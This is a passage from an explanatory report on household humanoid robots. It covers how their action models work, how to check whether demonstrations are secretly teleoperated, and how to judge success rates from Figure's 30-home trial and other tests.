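The blend is pure noise when *s* is 0 and the recorded movement when *s* is 1. The network receives the blend, the value of *s*, and *c*, which stands for the observation and context together. It has to output the direction from the noise to the movement, *a* − *z*. The loss is its squared error, averaged over many chunks, noise samples and values of *s*:

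*L*(*θ*) = E ‖*v*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>, *s*, *c*) − (*a* − *z*)‖²

Here *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's output and E means the average.

Suppose the recorded command for a single joint is 30 degrees and the random number is −10. At *s* = 0.25 the blend is 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0, and the network should output 30 − (−10) = 40. To produce a movement, the robot starts from noise alone and repeatedly adds a fraction of the network's output. π0.7 takes five steps, so each adds a fifth of the output. With a perfect network and a start at −10, each step would add 8, and the command would pass through −2, 6, 14 and 22 to reach 30.

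The kettle example shows why the method needs several steps. Pure noise contains no information about which route to take, so the best first output points towards the average of the two routes, which leads into the kettle. After a small step, the blend is slightly closer to one route because of the random numbers it started from. The next output points more towards that route, and the remaining steps move the blend onto it. A single large step would end at the average, as regression does. More steps give a more accurate movement but take longer, which is one reason π0.7 uses a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the *action expert*, for this part. Ai and colleagues also stop the action expert's training errors from changing the large vision-language network, which learns separately from a coded version of the same movements. They found that this made training more stable.

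Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, uses flow matching too, according to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*.

### The three layers of Helix

A large network understands requests better than a small one but runs too slowly to control a robot holding a cup. For the original Helix, Figure therefore paired a slow network, System 2, which has 7 billion parameters, with a fast one, System 1, which has 80 million. This version controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also controls the legs and adds a third network, System 0, for balance.

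| Layer | Updates per second | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2: meaning | 7 to 9 in the original Helix; Figure gives no figure for Helix 02 | Camera images, the robot's state, a request in words | A list of numbers that encodes the current goal |
| System 1: movement | 200 | That list, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, the position of every joint | A target for every joint, from legs to fingers |
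| System 0: balance | 1,000 | Those targets, the state of every joint, the motion of the body as a whole | A command to the actuator at each joint |

If System 2 still runs at about 8 updates a second, System 1 updates 25 times and System 0 125 times for each new goal. System 1 uses the most recent list of numbers from System 2 without waiting for a new one, so it works from a description of the kitchen as it was a moment earlier. Figure built the same lag into the original Helix's training so that the timing would match when the robot went to work.

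Figure trained both original networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperated movement. Another vision-language model then generated an instruction that would have produced the movement in each clip, so the operators did not have to describe what they were doing. Figure used plain regression, so the averaging problem evidently does not always stop that method from working. System 1 also predicts how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier for the robot to move on from picking up the cup to carrying it.

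Balance is hard to separate from a robot's other movements, since lifting something shifts its weight and taking a step changes what it can reach. Engineers used to handle this with separate controllers for walking and grasping, so the robot would walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure's System 0 is a small network of 10 million parameters that learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement while staying upright. It trained entirely in simulation, in over 200,000 environments running in parallel. Figure varied the conditions between them so that the network would not depend on the details of any one simulation. The company says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

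A four-minute video from Figure shows Helix 02 emptying and reloading a dishwasher. The robot performs 61 actions in the right order without human help, including closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. This is good evidence that the three layers can work together for several minutes, but a single video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

No one can read the list of numbers that Helix's System 2 passes to System 1. If π0.5 picks up the wrong thing, an engineer can check whether it wrote "pick up the bowl" or "pick up the cup", and so tell whether it misunderstood the request or grasped clumsily. With Helix, the engineer has to infer this from the robot's behaviour.

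### Predicting, programming and planning

A *world-action model* learns to predict what will happen next as well as what to do. For the cup, it might generate an image of the cup standing in the sink and then find the movements that would put the cup there. An image can show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

π0.7 borrows part of this idea. A separate network with 14 billion parameters draws what each camera should show at the end of the current step, and redraws it at least every four seconds. The policy then has the easier job of finding the movements that lead from the present image to the desired one. It became so much easier that Ai and colleagues included these pictures in only a quarter of the training examples. The pictures helped most with unusual requests, such as picking up whatever one would use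 to eat soup.

Companies that make video generators stand to benefit from this approach. Runway, a New York firm, released Praxis-1 in October 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) reports that it learns mostly from video filmed by an onlooker rather than from teleoperation. *Magic-W0* (2026) presents another world-action model and cites several more from the same year. These models must still learn from some other source which motor commands would produce the movements in a video. They can also predict things that will not happen. If a model predicts that a cup will stay balanced on the edge of the sink, a policy that tries to reproduce that picture will probably break the cup.

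A language model can instead write a program that controls the robot. Engineers give it a set of ready-made functions for seeing and moving, and it combines them. For the cup, it might write:

```
cup = find("cup")
sink = find("sink")
if grasp(cup):
    place(cup, sink)
else:
    look_again(cup)
```

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* says this method, called *Code as Policies*, has attracted new attention because AI models have become good at writing and debugging software. People can read the program before the robot runs it, and the program can check whether a step worked. But the program can only do what its functions allow. If `grasp` fails on wet china, better programming will not help much. A robot that has dropped a glass also cannot undo the failed attempt, as a coding agent easily could. One system in the survey, Harness VLA, addresses the limits of the functions by letting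 the language model call a trained vision-language-action model as one of them.

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move a joint by itself. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the planner works out the steps, passes them to the movement model, which is a vision-language-action model, and monitors the result. It can retry a step that fails. The jobs last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one demonstration, the movement model had an Apollo 2 humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a green bin on a low shelf. Parada acknowledges that the robots are still slow.

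In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new movement model, which it calls its most capable (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The company says the model can control anything from a tabletop robot to a whole humanoid, including the humanoid's balance.

The planner has to divide a task into steps of a suitable size. If a step is too large, the movement model fails, and if the planner specifies every small motion, coordination between the two takes up the time. Because different networks produce the robot's speech and movement, it can discuss a dishwasher intelligently and then fail to open it.

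These approaches combine easily. π0.7 has one network that plans in words, another that predicts images and a policy that controls the robot's movements. Judging by the published systems, the field is heading towards such mixtures. Asking which component failed when a robot drops a cup is probably more useful than asking which single method will win.

### How small mistakes add up

Most of these policies learn largely by imitating skilled operators, whose demonstrations include few mistakes. If the robot grips the cup slightly too high, the cup tilts, and few demonstrations contain a tilted cup. The robot's next command is therefore less reliable and may make the error worse. Engineers call this *compounding error*, and the problem grows with the length of the task.

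Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how bad it can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task takes *T* decisions and each wrong one costs at most 1. In situations that the expert would encounter, the learner chooses wrongly with probability *ε*. Then

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *εT*²

where *J* is the expected total cost of the task. The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of *T* decisions, with probability at most *ε* each time, and can spoil up to *T* decisions from then on.

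π0.7 makes about two decisions a second if it carries out 25 commands from each chunk and each chunk counts as one decision. At that rate, putting a cup in the sink in 30 seconds takes 60 decisions. Let *ε* be one in a thousand, a made-up but respectable figure. If mistakes had no after-effects, the robot would get an average of 0.06 decisions wrong. The bound allows 0.001 × 60² = 3.6. Five minutes of washing-up takes 600 decisions, and the bound rises to 360, more than half the job. The task is ten times as long and the possible loss is a hundred times as large.

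This is a worst case, although Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the loss grows this way. In a kitchen, a robot can often recover from its mistakes. If it misses a cup, it can usually reach for it again, and only some mistakes, such as dropping the cup, can't be undone. Predicting actions in chunks also helps because the robot makes fewer decisions, but it then moves for longer without correcting itself.

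Ross and Bagnell proposed a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) starts by training a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task with that policy, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot gets into, including the tilted cups. The engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly *uεT*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and *ε* is now the error rate in situations that the robot itself reaches. If recovering from a mistake takes at most five decisions and *ε* is still one in a thousand, the bound for the washing-up falls from 360 to about 3. This improvement disappears when recovery is impossible, because *u* is then as large as the rest of the task.

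One way to train a robot is to let it work until it makes a mistake, then take over by teleoperation and record the correction. This is more practical than having a person label every moment of the robot's movement with the correct joint angles. The training data for π0.7 include such corrections, along with recordings of earlier models working alone. System 0 in Helix 02 also learns from its own mistakes, but it does so by practising in simulation, without an expert to correct it.

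Human corrections are most useful for the kinds of problems robots have already had, and a new home can cause different ones. Companies therefore have a reason to keep people ready to take over even from robots that work fairly well, because each rescue prevents a breakage and provides an example for the next round of training.

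## Checking that no person is steering

A company that keeps operators on call to rescue its robots can also use them to make a robot look more capable than it is. Rehearsing a sequence of movements, or editing or speeding up a video, can have a similar effect. Each method leaves different traces, so a check that exposes one may miss another.

### Operators, rehearsals and editing

A remote operator usually wears a virtual-reality headset that shows what the robot's cameras see, and holds controllers that the robot's hands follow. Software often handles balance and walking, so a steady walk is not evidence that the robot is working alone. Remote control can cause a short delay before the robot reacts, because images have to reach the operator and commands have to come back, but autonomous robots with slow models also pause. Staff who stay near the robot with unexplained equipment are a better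 clue, as are robot gestures that only make sense for a human body.

In a rehearsed sequence, the robot replays movements that engineers stored in advance, perhaps with a controller that corrects its balance. The timing is the same at every performance, and the robot responds little to its surroundings. WHYY's *The rise of personal robots* mentions a Unitree G1 humanoid that accidentally kicked a child in the stomach during a martial arts routine. A replayed routine would explain the kick, but a robot using its cameras could also have missed the child.

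Editing can make an unreliable robot look dependable. If a robot succeeds at a chore once in five attempts, a crew that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Cuts can also hide a person putting a dropped cup back on the table. Speeding up the film hides slowness. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes a test in which 1X's NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt, which would last 12 seconds at ten times normal speed. Viewers can look for shadows that jump, clocks that run fast and people who move jerkily. They can also time falling objects. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, but only 0.11 seconds in a video at four times normal speed. A fast video is not dishonest if the maker prints the speed on the screen.

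### Optimus at Tesla's events

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a film studio near Los Angeles. *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in The Star, cites insiders who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked by themselves. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would walk among them, PC Gamer reports. That was accurate, but he did not mention the operators on the webcast. When guests asked, a voice from one bartending robot admitted that a human was assisting it.

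One insider told Bloomberg that Musk asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready. The short notice explains why Tesla used operators but not why it kept quiet about them.

Some observers noticed signs of remote operation at the time. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* relays a report that each robot had a Tesla employee with a signalling device nearby. ITC.ua reports that the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee played charades with an Optimus and wrote that it was either the greatest demonstration of its kind ever or mostly remote operation. TechSpot thought the bartender's voice revealed a human operator when it stumbled over the word "autonomous". Conversation is a much weaker clue now that language models can chat fluently and synthetic voices can hesitate.

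Another Optimus was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 when it knocked some off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. People who saw the video suspected that an operator had just taken off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, writes that nobody outside the company knows what happened, and that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in headsets and motion-capture suits, so the robot could conceivably have learned the gesture from a recording. An operator seems the simpler explanation, but the video doesn't show whether there was one.

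Two months earlier, Musk had said that an Optimus practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated". Even if that was true, the robot could have learned a fixed routine beforehand.

### NEO in reviewers' hands

1X was more open about its operators. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in October 2025, an operator in a headset used the robot to put forks in a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold a sweater and fetch water from the fridge, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that the operator introduced himself and said he was "in a different room in the building". With the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, the robot lost its balance and could not pick an object up from the floor, and a person again had to finish the jobs.

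At the launch that month, 1X said that NEO would autonomously open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*). The launch video marked autonomous scenes with on-screen text. Brownlee counted two, in which NEO answered the door and put away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything marked as AI was fully autonomous and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. He also said that operators would do much of the work at first and that early buyers would have to let employees see into their homes.

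The company is less clear on its website, where it describes NEO as working "autonomously by default". A buyer can learn from this how a chore begins, but not how many chores the robot can finish.

Customers' experience will be a better guide than the reviewers' sessions, but 1X has been slow to deliver NEO to them. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that production had begun and that the first private customers would get their robots by the end of the year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". Under the arrangements that Компьютерра describes, an operator may connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and owners can have the system blur people and put rooms off limits. A ring on the robot's head lights up during the session, so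 owners should be able to see when an operator is connected, as long as 1X's software always switches the ring on.

### Missing labels in 2026

On 28 October 2026, Token Runner, a small AI news site, checked ten videos from six robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. All three Figure videos had one, and the video from the Chinese company AGIBOT had partial labels. The three Boston Dynamics videos had none, nor did the videos from UBTECH and Unitree. The site could not check the 1X video. It found no video that stated when a person was steering.

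The Unitree video shows the H2-X humanoid fighting off an intruder and lifting a car. Token Runner could not establish whether an operator was involved. The lack of an autonomy label does not prove that one was, but Unitree is willing to claim autonomy, having labelled another post "Fully Autonomous" in September. *Media Monitor* points out that the video's caption gives the claimed eight hours' endurance as standing time.

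Honda avoided the problem the same month at the CEATEC trade show in Japan. It presented its machine as an "Avatar Robot", which a person operates remotely with help from AI, so viewers had no reason to credit the robot with the operator's skill. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes the live demonstration.

### Why makers use operators anyway

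Teleoperation is useful for more than impressing an audience, because developers can train control policies on the recordings. 1X trained NEO's 160-million-parameter movement model on real-world teleoperation, according to DroneXL (2025). Each booked session in a customer's home adds an example from a place engineers could not have reproduced in a laboratory. The customer therefore pays for a robot and also supplies training data for its successors.

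Makers also use remote operators as a fallback. *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, from the investment research site Sacra, describes remote control as a common way for humanoid makers to prevent failures in new situations, and predicts that operators will move from doing the work to handling rare problems. A robot that calls for help before it drops a pan of hot oil is better than one that carries on alone, but someone judging the robot needs to know how often it needs that help and whether the maker discloses this.

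### The checks, in order

The easiest first test is an unrehearsed request. The visitor might ask the robot to put a spoon in the left shoe by the door, which engineers are unlikely to have prepared for. If the robot does it, it is not replaying a fixed sequence. But a human operator could also do this easily, so success doesn't rule one out. Failure doesn't show much either, because an autonomous robot may lack the skill.

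Next, the visitor should change an object or the layout, preferably while the robot is working. If somebody slides a cup 20 centimetres, a robot replaying a recorded movement will close its hand on empty air, whereas one that keeps checking its cameras should follow the cup. Some scripted robots can adjust a grasp but still perform their steps in a fixed order. Putting one of the cups in the sink beforehand will expose these, because they will still try to fetch it from its old place. A person steering the robot would also adapt to these changes, probably better than the robot could on its own.

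The maker should provide uncut footage, at normal speed, of anything the visitor did not see in person. The recording should begin before the request and keep the whole robot and a clock in view. This rules out cuts and speeding up, but an operator in the next room may still be steering the robot, and the maker may have picked the best of fifty recordings. It helps to ask how many attempts the crew filmed.

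Intervention logs cover the work that no visitor saw. A useful log lists every task the robot attempted, and the time and length of every takeover, correction or stop, along with the reason for it. It should include spoken coaching, because a person who tells the robot each step is doing its planning. It should also record when anyone uses controls on the robot itself, such as the tablet Black describes, which lets staff stop or override Agility's Digit. The maker usually writes the log, which is a weakness, but a visitor can test it by noting every intervention during one day and comparing the two lists.

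Cutting the network connection comes last because it is the most disruptive check and the most informative. The maker should agree to it and have the robot in a safe position, as a two-legged machine may fall. The maker has to switch off the robot's own radios, because unplugging the home router may leave other connections working. NEO has 5G and Bluetooth as well as WiFi, and the operator in Stern's test was in the same building, where a local link would work without the internet. The visitor should then make a new request, since the robot might otherwise finish a movement it had stored. If it carries out the new request with no cable attached and nobody at its controls, no remote operator is steering.

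If the robot stops, it may have lost its operator, but it may also have lost an AI model that runs on a remote server, or its makers may have programmed it to halt whenever the connection drops. NEO carries an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer that lets it make basic decisions without a data centre, according to Компьютерра, so it should manage at least some simple tasks offline. If a robot depends on a remote model, the maker could run the model on a server in the same room, connect the two by a private link and cut all other connections. If that is impractical, the visitor has to rely on the logs and on inspecting the operators' control room.

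### Three takeovers in forty tasks

Suppose a robot attempts forty household tasks in a day, and a person takes over during three of them. The *intervention rate* is

3 ÷ 40 = 0.075

or 7.5 takeovers per hundred tasks. The robot got through the other 37 without help. If each task carries the same independent risk, its chance of completing a run of ten without a takeover is 0.925<sup>10</sup>, or about 46%. For a full day of forty, the chance is about 4%. An owner who goes out for the day should therefore expect somebody to be steering the robot at some point.

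A video of one task doesn't show how often a person takes over. This robot would finish a single task unaided more than nine times in ten, but a far worse robot that needed help with half its tasks would still finish at least one of three recorded attempts unaided 87.5% of the time. The two videos could look the same, while the logs would show 3 takeovers a day for the first robot and about 20 for the second.

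One day is still a small sample. With three takeovers in forty tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 20 per hundred tasks. Even a day with no takeovers would not rule out a rate of 7 per hundred, so a buyer should ask for several weeks of logs.

The intervention rate can also mislead if the maker chooses easy tasks, or if nobody steps in when the robot fails. A robot that leaves half the dishes dirty, with no operator watching, has an intervention rate of zero. Reports therefore need to give the number of completed tasks alongside the rate. According to Token Runner, Figure combines the two in its home trials by counting an attempt as a failure if a person has to intervene for safety.

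The length of each takeover also matters. If the forty tasks take eight hours and each of the three takeovers lasts eight minutes, a person is steering for 5% of the day. One operator could then in theory look after twenty such robots, though somewhat fewer in practice because calls for help would overlap. If each takeover lasts an hour, one operator can barely cover two robots.

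## Measuring physical skill in unfamiliar places

A log with no human takeovers shows that a robot worked unaided, but not that it could do the same work in another house. Makers often train a robot in the place where they later film it. A buyer wants to know how well the robot will work in a home its engineers have never seen, with unfamiliar towels and cups, and perhaps on a chore nobody taught it.

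### Home, object and task

A new home, a new object and a new task are separate tests, and a robot can pass one and fail the others. A new home changes the height of the bed, the lighting and the space the robot has to stand in. A new object may look unfamiliar or handle differently, as a thick bath towel does if the robot has only folded thin ones. A new task is usually harder than either, because the robot has no recorded example of the right movements and may have no information about what the finished job looks like. *RDT2*, which introduces a general-purpose robot model, also lists new instructions and new robot arms among the changes that make robots hard to adapt.

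Physical Intelligence found some evidence that these abilities come from different kinds of training. It trained versions of its π0.5 model with parts of the data left out, then measured how often the robot followed instructions. With familiar kinds of objects, the full model and a version trained without images and text from the web both followed instructions 86% of the time. With unfamiliar kinds, leaving out the web data lowered the figure from 94% to 80%, an effect that a test using only familiar objects would have missed.

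Recordings from many other homes improved performance in both conditions. Without them, the robot followed instructions 66% of the time with familiar objects and 33% with unfamiliar ones. Following an instruction is easier than completing the task, since a robot that reaches for the right cup may still drop it. With familiar objects, the full model completed the task 83% of the time, and the version without those recordings did so 57% of the time.

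### What robots could do in February 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey published by the research group Epoch AI, is the best baseline for the year. It grades 14 tasks on a five-step scale, based on the best robot for each, humanoid or not. Picking varied items in warehouses and underwater inspection reached the top grade, "production deployment". Delivering food and carrying a person through a large building reached "pilot deployment". All four tasks either mostly involve getting around or take place where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Getting around requires less precision than handling objects, since an error of 10 centimetres matters little when a robot crosses a room but would make it miss a glass.

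None of the household tasks had got beyond the laboratory grades.

| Task | Grade in February 2026 | What robots had not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial work on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Dependable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Dishes, storage and surfaces, all by one robot |
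| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Coping with new plants and pots |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A complete pasta dish or salad, or learning a recipe from a few examples |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain thought this mattered little in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works. The main bottleneck was applying skills to new places, objects and tasks. They advised readers not to assume that a robot can do this unless its makers have explicitly shown it. They also estimated that a general-purpose robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000.

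### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested transfer on a larger scale that September. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video of its Figure 03 humanoid working in them. The robot ran Helix 2.5, a model Figure had pretrained on recordings of people doing everyday activities.

The three chores were tidying toys, folding towels and making a bed. Figure had trained the robot on all of them elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of Figure's write-up, reports that an AI model compared the toys, towels and bedding with the objects in the chore-specific training data, and that people then checked its results. The robot used each home's own sofas, beds and work surfaces.

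Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels in any position, or pulled the bedding about, depending on the chore. The robot had to finish the whole chore within a time limit. Folding only three of the four towels counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. Figure used three versions of the model, one for each chore, and kept each unchanged across all 30 homes. All three were adapted from the same pretrained model, but the test does not show one policy doing all three chores.

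To find out how much the pretraining contributed, Figure ran the same trials with a second set of policies. These had the same design and the same chore-specific training but started from random numbers. 박정환 copied the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes a towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
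| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 1 minute a toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

News reports differ on the last number. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, gives 8% for the robot without pretraining, while the Chinese technology site 智东西 gives 9% in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Both numbers come from Figure, which wrote 9% in its text and 8% in its chart. The correct value is 8.3%, or 35 out of 420. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that pretraining raised the success rate by 522%, which is the increase from 9% to 56%. The counts give an increase of 577%, so Figure's rounding slightly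 understated its result.

爱范儿 also describes the evaluation as blind, which would mean that whoever scored a trial did not know which version was running. The gap is also too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation. But the comparison was easy to win, because the policies without pretraining started from nothing. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network that could already interpret pictures and words. The result therefore shows that pretraining on Figure's recordings of people is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual kind.

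In 智东西's account of the video, the robot collected the toys in about a minute and a half and spent more than five minutes on four towels. It missed one toy on the first attempt and tried again from another angle. A person handed it the basket, a small intervention that a scoring rule about safety interventions would not count.

### Transfer or reliability

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two competitors criticised Figure's 56% success rate within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that the robot had failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, defines generalisation as working every time in a new place, so he took Figure's numbers as proof that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise.

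Zhao's point is fair, and it matters in homes with fragile furniture. Ensslen's confuses how skilled a robot is with how well its skill transfers to new places. To separate the two, a tester also needs the robot's success rate in a familiar place. If a robot makes the bed in 67% of attempts both in strange bedrooms and in the bedroom where it trained, its skill is mediocre but has transferred perfectly. If it succeeds in 99% of attempts where it trained and 67% elsewhere, the problem is transfer.

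Figure provided something close to this by comparing Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for the same job, which it had trained on data from the test location. According to 华尔街见闻, the two had similar success rates, although Helix 2.5 used half as much chore-specific data and worked in new homes. This suggests that many of the 183 failures were due more to the difficulty of the chores than to the unfamiliarity of the homes. The evidence is indirect because the two models differ in other ways. Running Helix 2.5 in a home where Figure had collected data would be a cleaner test.

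Physical Intelligence had made a similar comparison with π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen. Rivière and Denain report that after training on data from around 104 homes, the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. Both companies' results suggest that by 2026, robots lost much less performance than one might have expected when they did a trained chore in a new home, but doing the chore dependably in any home was still difficult.

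极客公园's reporter also cautioned that the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. Rented homes may well be emptier than lived-in ones. A family home with a dog, in the middle of a school week, would be a harder test of the same three chores.

### Other tests with similar numbers

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday jobs that robots found hard, such as opening doors, turning a key and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence took up the challenge, and its robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average. This score isn't comparable with Figure's 56%, because the Olympics measured how quickly a pretrained model can learn a difficult skill, while Figure's trial measured whether easier skills still work in a different home. Physical Intelligence adapted its model to each job, mostly with less than nine hours of data, and did not show that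 the skills worked on other objects. In the demonstration with the key, the robot turned it to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain took as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks.

The BEHAVIOR challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford University, takes place entirely in simulation. Its 2025 edition set 50 long household jobs and supplied 10,000 recorded demonstrations to learn from. Ilia Larchenko and colleagues won with an adapted version of π0.5 that scored about 26%, even with credit for partly finished jobs. The low score suggests that long chores are still hard for robots, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular robot will behave, because simulated cloth, water and friction differ from the real ones. Simulation does allow every team to be tested in the same rooms, which no company's own trial can offer.

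Sunday Robotics reported a much higher figure than any of these. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 garments in 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62% for towels, because each of Sunday's trials was a single garment and each of Figure's was four towels and a basket. If the four towels in a trial succeed or fail independently, a 62% chance of finishing all four implies roughly 89% for each, since 0.89<sup>4</sup> is about 0.62. Sunday's robot still did much better, though with different fabrics and in a different setting.

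The same arithmetic changes the ranking of Figure's chores. Tidying toys had the worst score, and Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* gives reasons the job is hard, including unpredictable clutter and narrow paths between the furniture. But a robot that tidies all 14 toys 40% of the time gets each toy right about 94% of the time. It was probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, but had more chances to fail.

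Paying customers have so far bought robot work mostly outside the home. Robots from the start-up DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A laundry can refold the rejects, which numbered around 2,000, or about 20 a day. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices over more than six months. The company says remote operators had to handle many of the unusual situations. Rivière and Denain estimate that its robots take out a rubbish bag at about a tenth of a person's speed.

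### Which grades are out of date

The bedroom grade is the most out of date. In February, Rivière and Denain saw no indication that Figure's robot could tidy outside a controlled setting, and they described bedroom demonstrations in general as slow, with some videos sped up tenfold. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* has since shown two humanoids tidying a bedroom together in under two minutes, including hanging up clothes and making the bed. Helix 2.5 then made 94 beds in unfamiliar homes. The grade should now be higher than "Validated in lab", but not as high as "Pilot deployment", because the robots were performing a test set by their maker rather than working for a customer.

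Package sorting has also advanced. Figure's evidence in February was one hour of uncut footage at a conveyor belt, where its system sorted about four times slower than a worker, and the survey graded the task "validated in lab". 华尔街见闻 mentions a later run of 200 hours. Figure trained that system on data from the site where it would work, which is acceptable in a warehouse that stays the same.

Sunday's result on 785 test garments strengthens the case that robots can do laundry reliably, but the laundry grade was based on the fact that nobody had sold a robot service for the full range of clothes, which is still true. Helix 2.5 has no bearing on cooking, watering plants or taking out the trash, and their low grades still look right. The kitchen grade also holds, because Figure's 30-home trial took place in living rooms and bedrooms.

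No result here involved a chore that the robot had never practised. 极客公园 says that OpenAI's GPT-6 has raised expectations for unpractised tasks. When given a task it was not specifically trained for, the model works out the goal from context, tries something, and corrects itself after seeing the result. It is not yet notable for fast or steady control of a robot. Observers who have watched it learn this way are less impressed by a robot that needs separate training to handle towels.

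### How far to trust a success rate

Figure's 56% is an estimate, and a second run of 420 trials would give a slightly different number. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of trials. With *p* = 237/420 = 0.564, the square root is 0.024 and the interval runs from about 52% to 61%.

This formula treats the trials as independent, which they were not. There were 14 per home on average, and a home with a low bed and plenty of floor space makes every attempt easier. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

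1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of trials per home and *ρ* measures how alike the results within one home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.1, an invented but modest value, the factor is 2.3. The 420 trials then carry as much information as 183 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 49% and 64%. In the extreme case where the home decides everything, Figure really had only 30 trials, and the interval runs from 39% to 74%. For this reason, ten trials in each of 30 homes are worth more than 300 trials in one. Neither interval covers the possibility that Bay Area rentals are easier than other homes.

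High reliability takes many trials to establish. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a probability of 0.99<sup>n</sup> of completing *n* trials without a failure, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A tester who sees about 300 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time. After 30 successes in a row, the tester can claim only about 90% with the same confidence. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 99% claim from about 300 to about 470. Even Sunday's 778 successes out of 785 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 98.2% to 99.6%.

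At the speed in Figure's video, 300 trials of folding four towels would take at least 25 hours, which is easy for a company to run but too long for a visitor. A visitor's own test can show that a robot is bad, but evidence that it is very good has to come from long records.

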